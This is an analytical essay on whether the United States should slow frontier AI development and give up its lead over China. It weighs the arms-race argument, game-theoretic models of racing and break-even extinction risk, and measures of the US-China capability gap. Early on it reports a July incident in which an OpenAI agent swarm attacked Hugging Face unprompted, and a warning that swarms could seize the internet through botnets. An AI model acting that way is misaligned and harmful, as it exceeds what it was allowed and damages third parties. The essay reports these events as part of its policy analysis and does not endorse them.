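# Is a lead in AI worth giving up if extinction risk is low or AGI is out of reach?

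## The question and the terms it depends on

The arms-race argument is a common objection to slowing AI development. Its proponents argue that if one country slows down, a rival will get ahead and the world will be no safer. The countries in question are nearly always the United States and China, which lead the field. The strength of the objection depends on what AI can become, how dangerous it would then be, and what a country loses when it stops being first.

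On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking his own industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer as a result. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to target it. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

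He proposed a milder remedy than a pause, which he called "pacing". Model training would continue, but companies would have time to make each model safe and outsiders would have time to check. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He also claimed that a coordinated slowdown would preserve both commercial advantage and the American lead.

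Officials in Washington responded within a day. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and that President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, conceded that rogue AI was a risk but ranked it well below the risk that a malevolent actor gets better AI than America has to protect itself, according to Gulf News' *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need*.

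Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, had taken this position before the essay appeared. Seth (2026) reported it in June in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September Bessent told an audience in Washington that there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. After the essay he repeated the point to a House committee, saying that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He replied most directly in an interview with Axios. He called the warnings exaggerated and unhelpful and said that America could not let the Chinese overtake it, according to elbalad.news' Arabic-language report, *وزير الخزانة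 الأمريكي*.

Amodei and the administration both want the lead in AI. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Amodei's essay also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and to stop selling advanced AI chips to China. In a sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He and the administration disagree about whether slowing down would mean losing the lead, and about how much danger there is to justify it.

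### The arms-race argument, premise by premise

Politicians tend to compress the argument into a line or two. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. China will keep developing frontier AI, the most capable systems that exist at a given time, whatever the United States does.
2. If the United States slows down while China continues, it will lose its lead.
3. Losing the lead would cost the United States a great deal in living standards, security and political values.
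4. That cost is larger than the harm that slowing down would prevent.
5. Therefore the United States should not slow down.

Bessent put the prediction about China most bluntly: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." The same report, NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, also cites Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, who said that China pushes so hard because it would never let any country dominate AI. If Gao is right, Chinese effort is partly a response to American effort, and it is too strong to say that China will continue "whatever the United States does". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that leaves China permanently in second place. That leaves room for a deal on other terms, but none is near. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race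 with China* (2026) describes the dialogue that the two governments have since set up as covering model testing and serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development.

Whether slowing down would lose the lead depends partly on how large the lead is. Amodei, who denies that it would, assumes a slowdown shared by several companies and eventually by countries. The administration's allies have been inconsistent about this. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the AI companies they should go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and Bessent said something similar to Axios. But if a slower American industry lets China win the race, it does so whether a law or the companies' own caution slowed it. Sacks's complaint makes more sense as an objection to regulation. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an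 AI slowdown* reports that he suspects the large laboratories of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

The claim that second place would be very damaging gets the least support from the people who rely on it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination, and why people stop considering manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics once AI is involved. The same questions can fairly be asked about Bessent's "no day after tomorrow".

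The answer also depends on whether AI is more dangerous than losing the lead in it. Trump denies that AI is dangerous, calling the warnings a hoax and saying that robots would not take over the world. Hassett accepts the danger but thinks a hostile power with better AI is worse. Evidence that AI systems can escape control would refute Trump's argument, but it would refute Hassett's only if it also showed that this danger was greater than the one from a hostile power. Gulf News quotes an Anthropic employee who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, but this is one insider's belief, which nobody has measured. Someone who shares it could still reject a slowdown, but only if they think China would expose everyone to the same risk.

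The case for slowing down also depends on premises. AI company employees signed an open letter asking governments to build the means to control the pace of automated AI research. In *should we pace ai self improvement*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with them. Someone could accept the first two and doubt the third for the reasons Johnson gives.

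### AGI, extinction risk and a lead

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Its breadth distinguishes it from AI that excels only in some areas. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe current systems as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A system with those abilities would still fall short of AGI if it could not also do the work of a competent manager or lawyer. Bessent prefers the term "super intelligence", which usually means AI well beyond the human level, a higher bar than AGI.

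Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI kills all humans. The dangers that dominate the news fall short of this. Nearly everybody would survive Amodei's botnet. Bill Gates, whom elbalad.news also cites, has warned that AI could cause a billion deaths, which would be far worse than any war but still not extinction. Some estimates also include permanent loss of human control, which can only raise the figure, so they are not directly comparable with estimates of extinction alone. In his November essay, Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. Any extinction estimate therefore depends on assumptions about who builds AGI and how fast.

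A lead is the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. People use the word loosely. Bessent told Axios that he worried about Chinese models with 80 or 90 per cent of the capability of American ones, but that is a gap in quality, and nobody can convert it into months without knowing how quickly quality improves. Bauschard wants any claim about a lead to specify the capabilities, the size of the gap and how long it will last. Talk of "winning" assumes a decisive strategic advantage, which is a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, but a country can lead for years without gaining one.

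### What exactly a country would give up

Forgoing a lead means choosing to develop frontier AI more slowly than one could, or not at all, while a rival may continue. A country can give up any of three things, and it would lose much more by giving up some than others, but much of the public debate treats forgoing a lead as if it meant doing without AI.

- **The use of AI.** Firms, hospitals, schools and armed forces would do without it. Putting AI to use, whoever invented it, is called adoption.
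- **The development of frontier AI.** Laboratories would build more capable systems later, or never, while everybody went on using the systems that exist.
- **The margin over a rival.** The country would keep both its laboratories and its AI, but would no longer be ahead.

Most countries already use AI without having frontier laboratories of their own. American users also have foreign alternatives. The Straits Times reports worry in Washington about Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run), which are nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Treasury sees them as a threat to American companies, but they give businesses that want to use AI a cheaper supplier. Their availability suggests that a country that lost its lead would still have the technology. Access could still fail in a crisis if the supplier withheld its newest systems or the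 buyer was afraid to depend on them.

Policies can also separate the three. If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues would have companies move resources away from the riskiest automated research and towards safety, or towards spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. They want any intervention to slow that spread as little as possible, and they also want to extend the American lead over China. A broad ban on new data centres, which they count among the poorly reasoned responses that a public backlash might produce, would limit both use and development, because data centres run existing models as well as train new ones.

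The margin is different again because it depends on two countries. The United States could lose it even with every laboratory working at full speed, if China moved faster. It could also slow down and keep its margin, if China slowed by as much. Amodei hopes for roughly the second outcome, but Salib expects China to refuse a lasting deal of this kind.

### Three assumptions and one sum

The value of restraint depends on facts about the future that nobody yet knows, so it helps to consider three cases separately. In the first, no path to AGI exists, and AI keeps improving as a tool but never matches skilled people across the board. In the second, people can build AGI and the chance that it kills everyone is small. In the third, they can build it and that chance is substantial. A reader who finds all three possible can work out the answer for each and weight it by how likely that case seems.

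The same accounting serves for all of them:

*net value of refusing = harm avoided − (living standards forgone + security forgone + political values forgone)*

"Refusing" here covers slowing down as well as stopping. A positive result favours restraint and a negative one favours building. Each term is the difference between a future in which the country holds back and one in which it does not, so the harm avoided is smaller than it first appears. For example, using invented numbers, if the extinction risk is 5 per cent when both countries race and 4 per cent when China builds alone, American restraint avoids one percentage point of risk rather than five. Likewise, the living standards forgone are only the gains from being first, beyond what people would have got from adoption anyway. Hassett's malevolent actor with better AI belongs under security forgone, and counting it again as a harm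 of AI in general would bias the result.

If AGI is out of reach, AI poses almost no extinction risk, and restraint can only avoid lesser harms, such as cyberattacks or reckless use. But the benefit of leading is also smaller. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away is hard to believe if AI remains one useful tool among many. If AGI is possible at little risk, refusing to build it gives up the most relative to the harm avoided. If the risk is substantial, both the benefits given up and the harm avoided are large, and the answer depends on the probability of extinction. The break-even risk is the extinction probability at which building and not building have equal expected value.

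The terms are also hard to weigh separately because they tend to move together. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. By that reasoning, AI that makes a lead more valuable is also more dangerous. But a lead can also make it easier to be cautious. Fist and colleagues want a longer one partly because it gives the leading country more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. A country that gives up its lead early may have less room to slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous.

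This leaves open what the rival does. Three terms are useful here from game theory, the study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to build if the other builds. In deadlock, both sides would rather both build than neither build. Bessent's "China won't pause" fits a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told television interviewers that he hoped people in China would reach the same conclusion he had, and that a mutual slowdown should be easy to arrange. It would be easy in a stag hunt, provided each side could see that the other had slowed down.

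## When refusing to build pays against a rival

Coxon thought a mutual slowdown should be easy to arrange, while Bessent expects China to carry on regardless. They are assuming different games, and which game two countries are in depends largely on how likely AI is to destroy them both. A few simple models show where one game turns into another. In each model, two sides choose whether to build or hold back, and every outcome has a payoff, a number for how good it is. If an outcome is uncertain, its payoff is the average of the possible results, weighted by probability.

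### From arms race to stag hunt

The simplest models are in Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. She starts with an ordinary arms race. Weapons cost one unit to build, and a side that ends up with more of them takes everything the other side has, which is worth ten. A side that builds alone gains 9, and its unarmed rival loses 10. If both build equally, each loses 1, and if neither builds, both get 0. Each side does better by building whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

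Grace then changes the rules so that building by either side destroys everything. Everybody loses ten, and builders also lose the one unit they spent. A side that builds alone now gets −11, against 0 if neither side builds. If its rival is already building, a side gets −11 by joining in and −10 by standing aside. Neither side has a reason to build in this game, which she calls the suicide race.

Most people's view of AI lies between these two games. In Grace's third game, any building destroys everything with some probability, and if the players survive they are back in the arms race. She works it out for a 50 per cent chance of doom. For any probability *p* the payoffs are:

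- building alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*
- both building: −1 − 10*p* each
- holding back while the rival builds: −10, since everything is lost either way

Building alone beats mutual restraint only if 9 − 20*p* is above zero, which means a risk *p* below 45 per cent. Joining a rival who is building beats standing aside as long as the risk is below 90 per cent. So the game is an arms race up to 45 per cent and a stag hunt from 45 to 90 per cent, and above 90 per cent nobody should build. At Grace's own 50 per cent, building alone yields −1, compared with 0 for mutual restraint, and racing yields −6, compared with −10 for standing aside, so each side does best by copying the other.

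Grace says she made the numbers up. Their oddest feature is that extinction is no worse than conquest, with a loss of ten units for each. If extinction meant a loss of 100 and nothing else changed, the payoff from building alone would be 9 − 110*p*, and the arms race would end at an extinction risk of about 8 per cent instead of 45. The 90 per cent threshold would not move, because a country whose rival is building faces extinction whether it joins in or not. Its choice depends only on whether avoiding defeat is worth the one unit it loses by building. If that loss is trivial next to the stakes, there is almost no level of risk at which a country should refuse to build when its rival is building.

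### The break-even risk

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, drops the cost of building altogether. *W* is the payoff from winning the race with an AI that stays under control, *L* the payoff from losing to a rival whose AI stays under control, and *D* the payoff from doom. Doom here means that humans lose control for good and probably die out, so it is a little broader than extinction. If nobody builds, both sides get zero. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the winner's AI matters, because the author assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one. With *p* as the chance of doom, the payoffs are:

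- building alone: (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*
- both building: (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD*
- holding back while the rival builds: (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD*

Nobody building is worth zero, so setting the first line to zero gives

*break-even risk = W / (W + |D|)*

where |*D*| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the break-even risk is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

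The post answers Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, he says, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the risk is "well north of 50%". Under the formula, that figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, because nobody has lost in either of the two outcomes it compares.

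The formula does not specify how bad doom is compared with how good winning is, and people disagree widely about this. One commenter on the post objected that the benefit of winning could outweigh the harm of doom if the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe for its own values. That would put the break-even risk above 50 per cent. The commenter also pointed out that a leader might personally care about living far longer with the help of superintelligence, though the post's author doubted that government officials think about this yet.

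The author also assumes that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which is strange for a technology that people expect to create wealth. If the payoffs are instead 10 for winning, −5 for losing and −90 for doom, a race is worth 2.5 − 92.5*p* to each side, and building alone is worth 10 − 100*p*. The table gives one side's payoffs at three levels of risk.

| Chance of doom | Neither builds | Builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Game |
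|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 9 | 1.6 | −5.9 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −2.1 | −9.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −16 | −22 | Stag hunt |

Below about 2.7 per cent the game is deadlock, and neither government would want a treaty. Between 2.7 and 10 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would like a treaty but each would gain by breaking it. Above 10 per cent it is a stag hunt, and neither would want to break a treaty if the other kept it.

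Deadlock appears only because AI makes the two sides better off on average. With *L* at −10, as in the post, there is no deadlock. If even the loser gained 5, because it could adopt the winner's inventions, deadlock would extend to a risk of about 7.7 per cent. So the more widely the benefits of AI spread, the harder it is to interest governments in mutual restraint when the risk is low.

Each government also acts on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose Washington puts it at 1 per cent and Beijing at 20 per cent. With these estimates, Washington builds regardless of what Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that nobody build, but if Washington is building, Beijing does better to build as well. One government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start the race, so it matters that Trump calls the warnings a hoax. The post emphasizes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10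 per cent or more, but a treaty would depend on what governments believe.

### Once the rival is building

In every row of the table, racing is better than letting the rival build alone. The gap is (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2, or 7.5(1 − *p*) with these numbers, which is positive unless doom is certain. The doom term *pD* cancels because the rival's AI is just as likely to kill everyone. A country that refuses to build therefore doesn't reduce the danger, and it gives up its even chance of being the winner if people survive. The arms-race argument is correct if the rival is going to build and the risk is the same whoever builds.

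Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach the same conclusion about slowing down. Their report for RAND, a US research organisation, assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and lets each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to arrive gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*, which covers misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has some chance *x* of arriving first, below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

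*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

and otherwise a coordination game, which works like a stag hunt. For example, if being first is worth 6 more than being second and the slower country keeps a 25 per cent chance of winning, the shared cost has to exceed 1.5 before mutual restraint becomes stable. But in every version they analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too, since it will pay *c* anyway.

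*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) gives a more pessimistic version, treating AGI as an investment that two states can make at any time. Financial theory normally predicts that investors wait when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan, a finance scholar, argues that states would not wait here because a disaster would harm the first to deploy and the follower equally. Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI is safe with 90 per cent probability, and a disaster causes each state a loss of 100. If safe AI is worth 5 and the first to deploy gets all of it, the expected payoff is −6.5 for deploying first and −10 for following. Deploying first is better than doing nothing only if the AI is worth more than about 12, but it is better than following if the AI is worth more than about 1.1. Between those two values, states rush to deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region,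 and expects that even a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs.

Tan's result depends on comparing first place only with second place. If both states wait, neither gets −10, and a pause that each believes the other will keep can be the best choice for both. Tan considers voluntary pauses unlikely to work because they leave the advantage of going first intact. That worry is reasonable below the break-even risk, but above it, going first has no advantage if the rival really is waiting. Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. If the winner must share the prize equally, neither state gains by going first. A penalty on the deployer alone does not cancel out of the comparison between first and second place, as shared ruin does, but it could not be collected after an extinction.

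In a stag hunt, a country has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. With the payoffs in the table and a 20 per cent risk, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than about 38 per cent likely to do the same. At a 12 per cent risk, only just above break-even, that threshold rises to about 77 per cent. Fear of losing also matters here, although it drops out of the break-even formula. If the penalty for losing were 50 instead of 5, the country would need to be about 71 per cent sure of its rival at a 20 per cent risk. The LessWrong post quotes a 2024 objection to arms control by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks any such agreement would be extremely unstable because being months behind could mean being permanently behind, and breaking out would be too easy. Good verification would answer his worry about breaking out, but not his worry about how much a country could lose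 by falling behind.

Countries also make this choice more than once. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. Each can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating permanently. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably many rounds away and steady development earns more in the meantime than a sprint. The threat of permanent acceleration is useful only to a country that can detect a sprint, and it deters less as AGI gets closer, since there may be no later round in which to punish the rival.

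### When racing itself adds risk

All these results assume that a race is no more dangerous than one country building alone. If a lone builder instead has a 2 per cent chance of causing doom and a race raises that chance to *q*, the payoffs from the table make letting the rival build alone worth −6.7 and joining the race worth 2.5 − 92.5*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 9.9 per cent, so refusing pays only if the race makes doom more than about five times as likely.

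That threshold is high, but it depends heavily on the payoffs. If doom were a loss of 990 instead of 90, making it 99 times as bad as winning is good, an increase in risk from 2 to about 2.7 per cent would be enough. If instead the loser came out 5 ahead, the risk would have to rise to about 4.5 per cent. So refusing can make sense to somebody who thinks second place is comfortable, or that extinction is far worse than any defeat, even if they believe racing adds only a few percentage points of risk or less. The RAND model changes in the same way. Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations that a second accelerating country might add to the shared cost. If it did, refusing would be the better choice whenever the extra cost was above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is also the threshold between their two games.

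Nobody has measured how much racing adds to the risk from AI, but there are several models of why it would. The earliest, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a ceiling *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

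If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the risk with *n* teams is

*risk = 1 − µ/(en)*

or zero where the formula gives less than that. With *µ* at 1, two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk altogether, and having five enemies instead of two raises it to 80 per cent. A high *µ* makes the race safer because skill then decides the outcome, and cutting corners gains little.

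Risk can rise when rivals know more about each other. With *µ* at 2, the formulas put the risk for two bitter enemies at zero if neither knows either side's skill, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader who can see a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. This complicates the case for verification, because inspectors who reassure two countries that both have slowed down may also show them how close the race is.

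In this model, a team with no rival would have no reason to skimp on safety, so the race causes all the danger. That result is almost inevitable because the model assumes that full safety removes all risk and that every step towards it slows a team down. If some of the risk from AI would remain however careful its builders were, racing would cause only the rest.

Armstrong and colleagues do not let a team drop out, but their payoffs show what would happen if one did. Take two teams with *µ* and *e* both at one half and no information about skill. If both race, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff is 0.375. If one leaves, the other can take full safety precautions, and the team that left does better, getting 0.5 from its rival's certain success. Refusing never benefits bitter enemies, because each places no value on the other's success. It also helps only if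 the remaining team becomes more careful. If China kept neglecting safety after the United States had dropped out, perhaps because it feared an American return, the United States would have lost the race and gained no safety.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model, so that the higher score usually but not always wins. They call a race decisive if a small edge in performance makes victory much more likely, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters a great deal, sacrificing safety does little to improve a country's chances of winning. In a highly decisive race, two rivals are less safe if they know each other's capabilities than if they keep them private. In less decisive races, openness makes them safer, because countries that learn they are far apart in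 capability compete less hard.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the remaining work would take, and they later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a world war had begun in the meantime, which would have encouraged secrecy and haste anyway, and the team had calculated that Teller's disaster was improbable.

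A long lead can reduce the pressure to take risks. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, an unfinished draft by Currie (2026), adds two racing teams to a model of how much extinction risk a society should accept for growth. Each unit of AI use adds 10 per cent to growth and about 1 per cent to the risk of extinction. The loser consumes 30 per cent less than the winner. Currie chose this moderate penalty because countries that lost the Second World War recovered, with Japan's output per person reaching 77 per cent of America's by 1980. The leader always wins in the model, but deterring the follower may require more risk than the leader would like. With a lead of 3.6 units or more, it can use the safest amount of AI that still makes sense for society as a whole and win anyway. With half that lead, it uses more than three times as much AI, and the chance of survival falls from about 67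 per cent to about 25 per cent.

The percentages mean little, since Currie says that a unit of lead has no clear real-world meaning in this version, but the reasoning is more useful. A country with a long lead can spend part of it on safety and slow down without being overtaken. If it instead sells its rival the means to catch up, it creates a close race, in which both sides take the most risk. Currie concludes that the United States should not sell chips to China. In his second, richer model, a leader can also deter its rival from racing by investing in safety, because the rival has less to fear from losing to a careful winner. He imagines China demanding extra safety measures in exchange for not racing.

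Enmity could undo the benefit of a long lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that may deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in work by Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap raises the risk if enmity is high. A bitter enemy that is far behind may decide it has nothing to lose by taking chances. Currie finds a milder form of this effect when the follower is very poor, since it then has more to gain from growth and less to fear from extinction.

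Currie and Tan also disagree about whether danger deters anyone from racing. In Tan's model, the size of the disaster has no effect on who rushes. In Currie's, a technology that is more dangerous from the start can leave people safer, because the follower backs off. The results differ because Currie's follower can get ahead only by adding risk that nobody would otherwise have run, which gives it a reason not to race, whereas Tan's follower faces the same chance of ruin whether it goes first or second. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a country that is behind could catch up by spending more on chips and staff, or only by skipping tests.

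Tan gets a different result when a state thinks its rival is more careless than itself. Going first then brings an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of failure. If ruin would mean a loss of 90, and a government believes it would fail 2 per cent of the time and its rival 4 per cent, the premium is 1.8. The premium grows with the loss from ruin, so the people most afraid of extinction can have the strongest reason to race, as long as they trust themselves more than the other side. Both sides may believe that they are the more careful one, though at most one can be right. A government that thought its rival was more careful would have an equally good reason to stand aside.

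### Slowing down and doing safety work

A country that stops trying to be first can still do safety research that others may use. Grace explores this with a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety. One of her examples seems to clearly favour racing. An AI built without any safety work has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, plus a 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future for a while. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities. It would also be a slightly worse winner, with a 5 per cent chance of spoiling even a well-built AI. A side that puts all its effort into safety reduces its chance of being first from 50 per cent to zero.

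Grace finds that one side should do only safety work even though the rival will then certainly win, because half of that work also protects the rival's AI. In a rough reconstruction of the numbers, the best future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and an unsafe AI that causes neither doom nor a mediocre future still leads to the best one. If both sides race, the expected value is about 0.86, almost regardless of who wins. If one side does only safety work, the rival wins with half of the safety problem solved, and the expected value rises to about 0.91.

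The result holds only if the rival would adopt the safety work and its victory would be nearly as good as one's own. If the best future were worth only half as much when the rival brought it about, racing would be worth about 0.65 and pure safety work about 0.45. Grace's imagined opponent raises both doubts, that a rival might ignore the research and that its values are probably worse. She replies that people of any country with such powerful AI would have a similar chance of making something good with it. Anyone who rejects this claim about political values will find her example unconvincing, even if they accept all the risk figures.

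Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their model, a race gets more dangerous as the loser's safety effort counts for more of the total. If neither country knows its own capability, and the loser's effort counts for as much as the winner's, two near-enemies with an enmity of 0.9 choose only 55 per cent of the safety they would choose if the winner's effort alone mattered. This is because part of each country's effort then helps only if its enemy wins, an outcome it hardly values. In their formula, the loser's effort also replaces some of the winner's, whereas in Grace's it adds to it. Grace asks what one side should do against a rival who is already doing no safety work, while Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what two states will do when each responds to the other. Giving safety research away therefore makes most sense for a country that could accept its rival's success, and whose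 rival would use the research without cutting back its own.

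## How large the lead is and how quickly it is lost

Currie measures a lead in abstract units, but analysts of the actual race measure it in months. They define the gap as the time between the best Chinese model and the first American model that had the same ability.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

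Epoch's figures show how rough a single comparison can be. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek scored 141.8 in May 2025, and Alibaba passed o1 in July with 145.3, which makes the gap seven months. But the plausible range for DeepSeek's score was 139.0 to 143.8. If its true score was one point above the estimate, China had caught up with o1 by May, and the gap was five months.

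The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured in months or points. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. If a much better closed model has come out in the past four months, an open model could match the best closed model from four months ago and still be many points behind.

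Other measures make the lead look much smaller. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a Stanford finding that Anthropic's top model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7 per cent. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) traces the figure to Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage means little because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point. On the usual scale, a 39-point difference means voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a narrow lead in chat users' preferences, which are weak evidence of how the models compare on difficult work.

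Developers also choose flattering tests. When the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Yet a joint American and British government assessment put K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found two other Chinese open-weight models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

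By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison that put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47, though the firm had recently changed its method.

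All these figures date a model by its public release. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the true lead is probably longer. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months for this in a December 2026 analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. The two months are the author's personal estimate, and adding them to Epoch's average gives a lead of about nine months.

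### What Chinese companies gain by following

How long China would need to match today's best American model depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work, so we can't determine it just from how long ago American models reached China's current level. ChinaTalk considers the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate the most careful. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. From this difference and the way capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP infers that China should be about 13 months behind.

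IFP then estimates that Chinese companies close about 6.5 months of that gap, or half, by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch observes, which gives the estimate some support, but other combinations would fit equally well. For example, if the difference in computing power were worth only ten months, distillation would need to recover just 3.5 months to leave the same gap.

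Estimates of how much computing power adds to the lead vary. IFP's figures imply that each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes a fivefold advantage and expects China to be only three to six months behind, partly because each country's chips are divided among many companies and uses.

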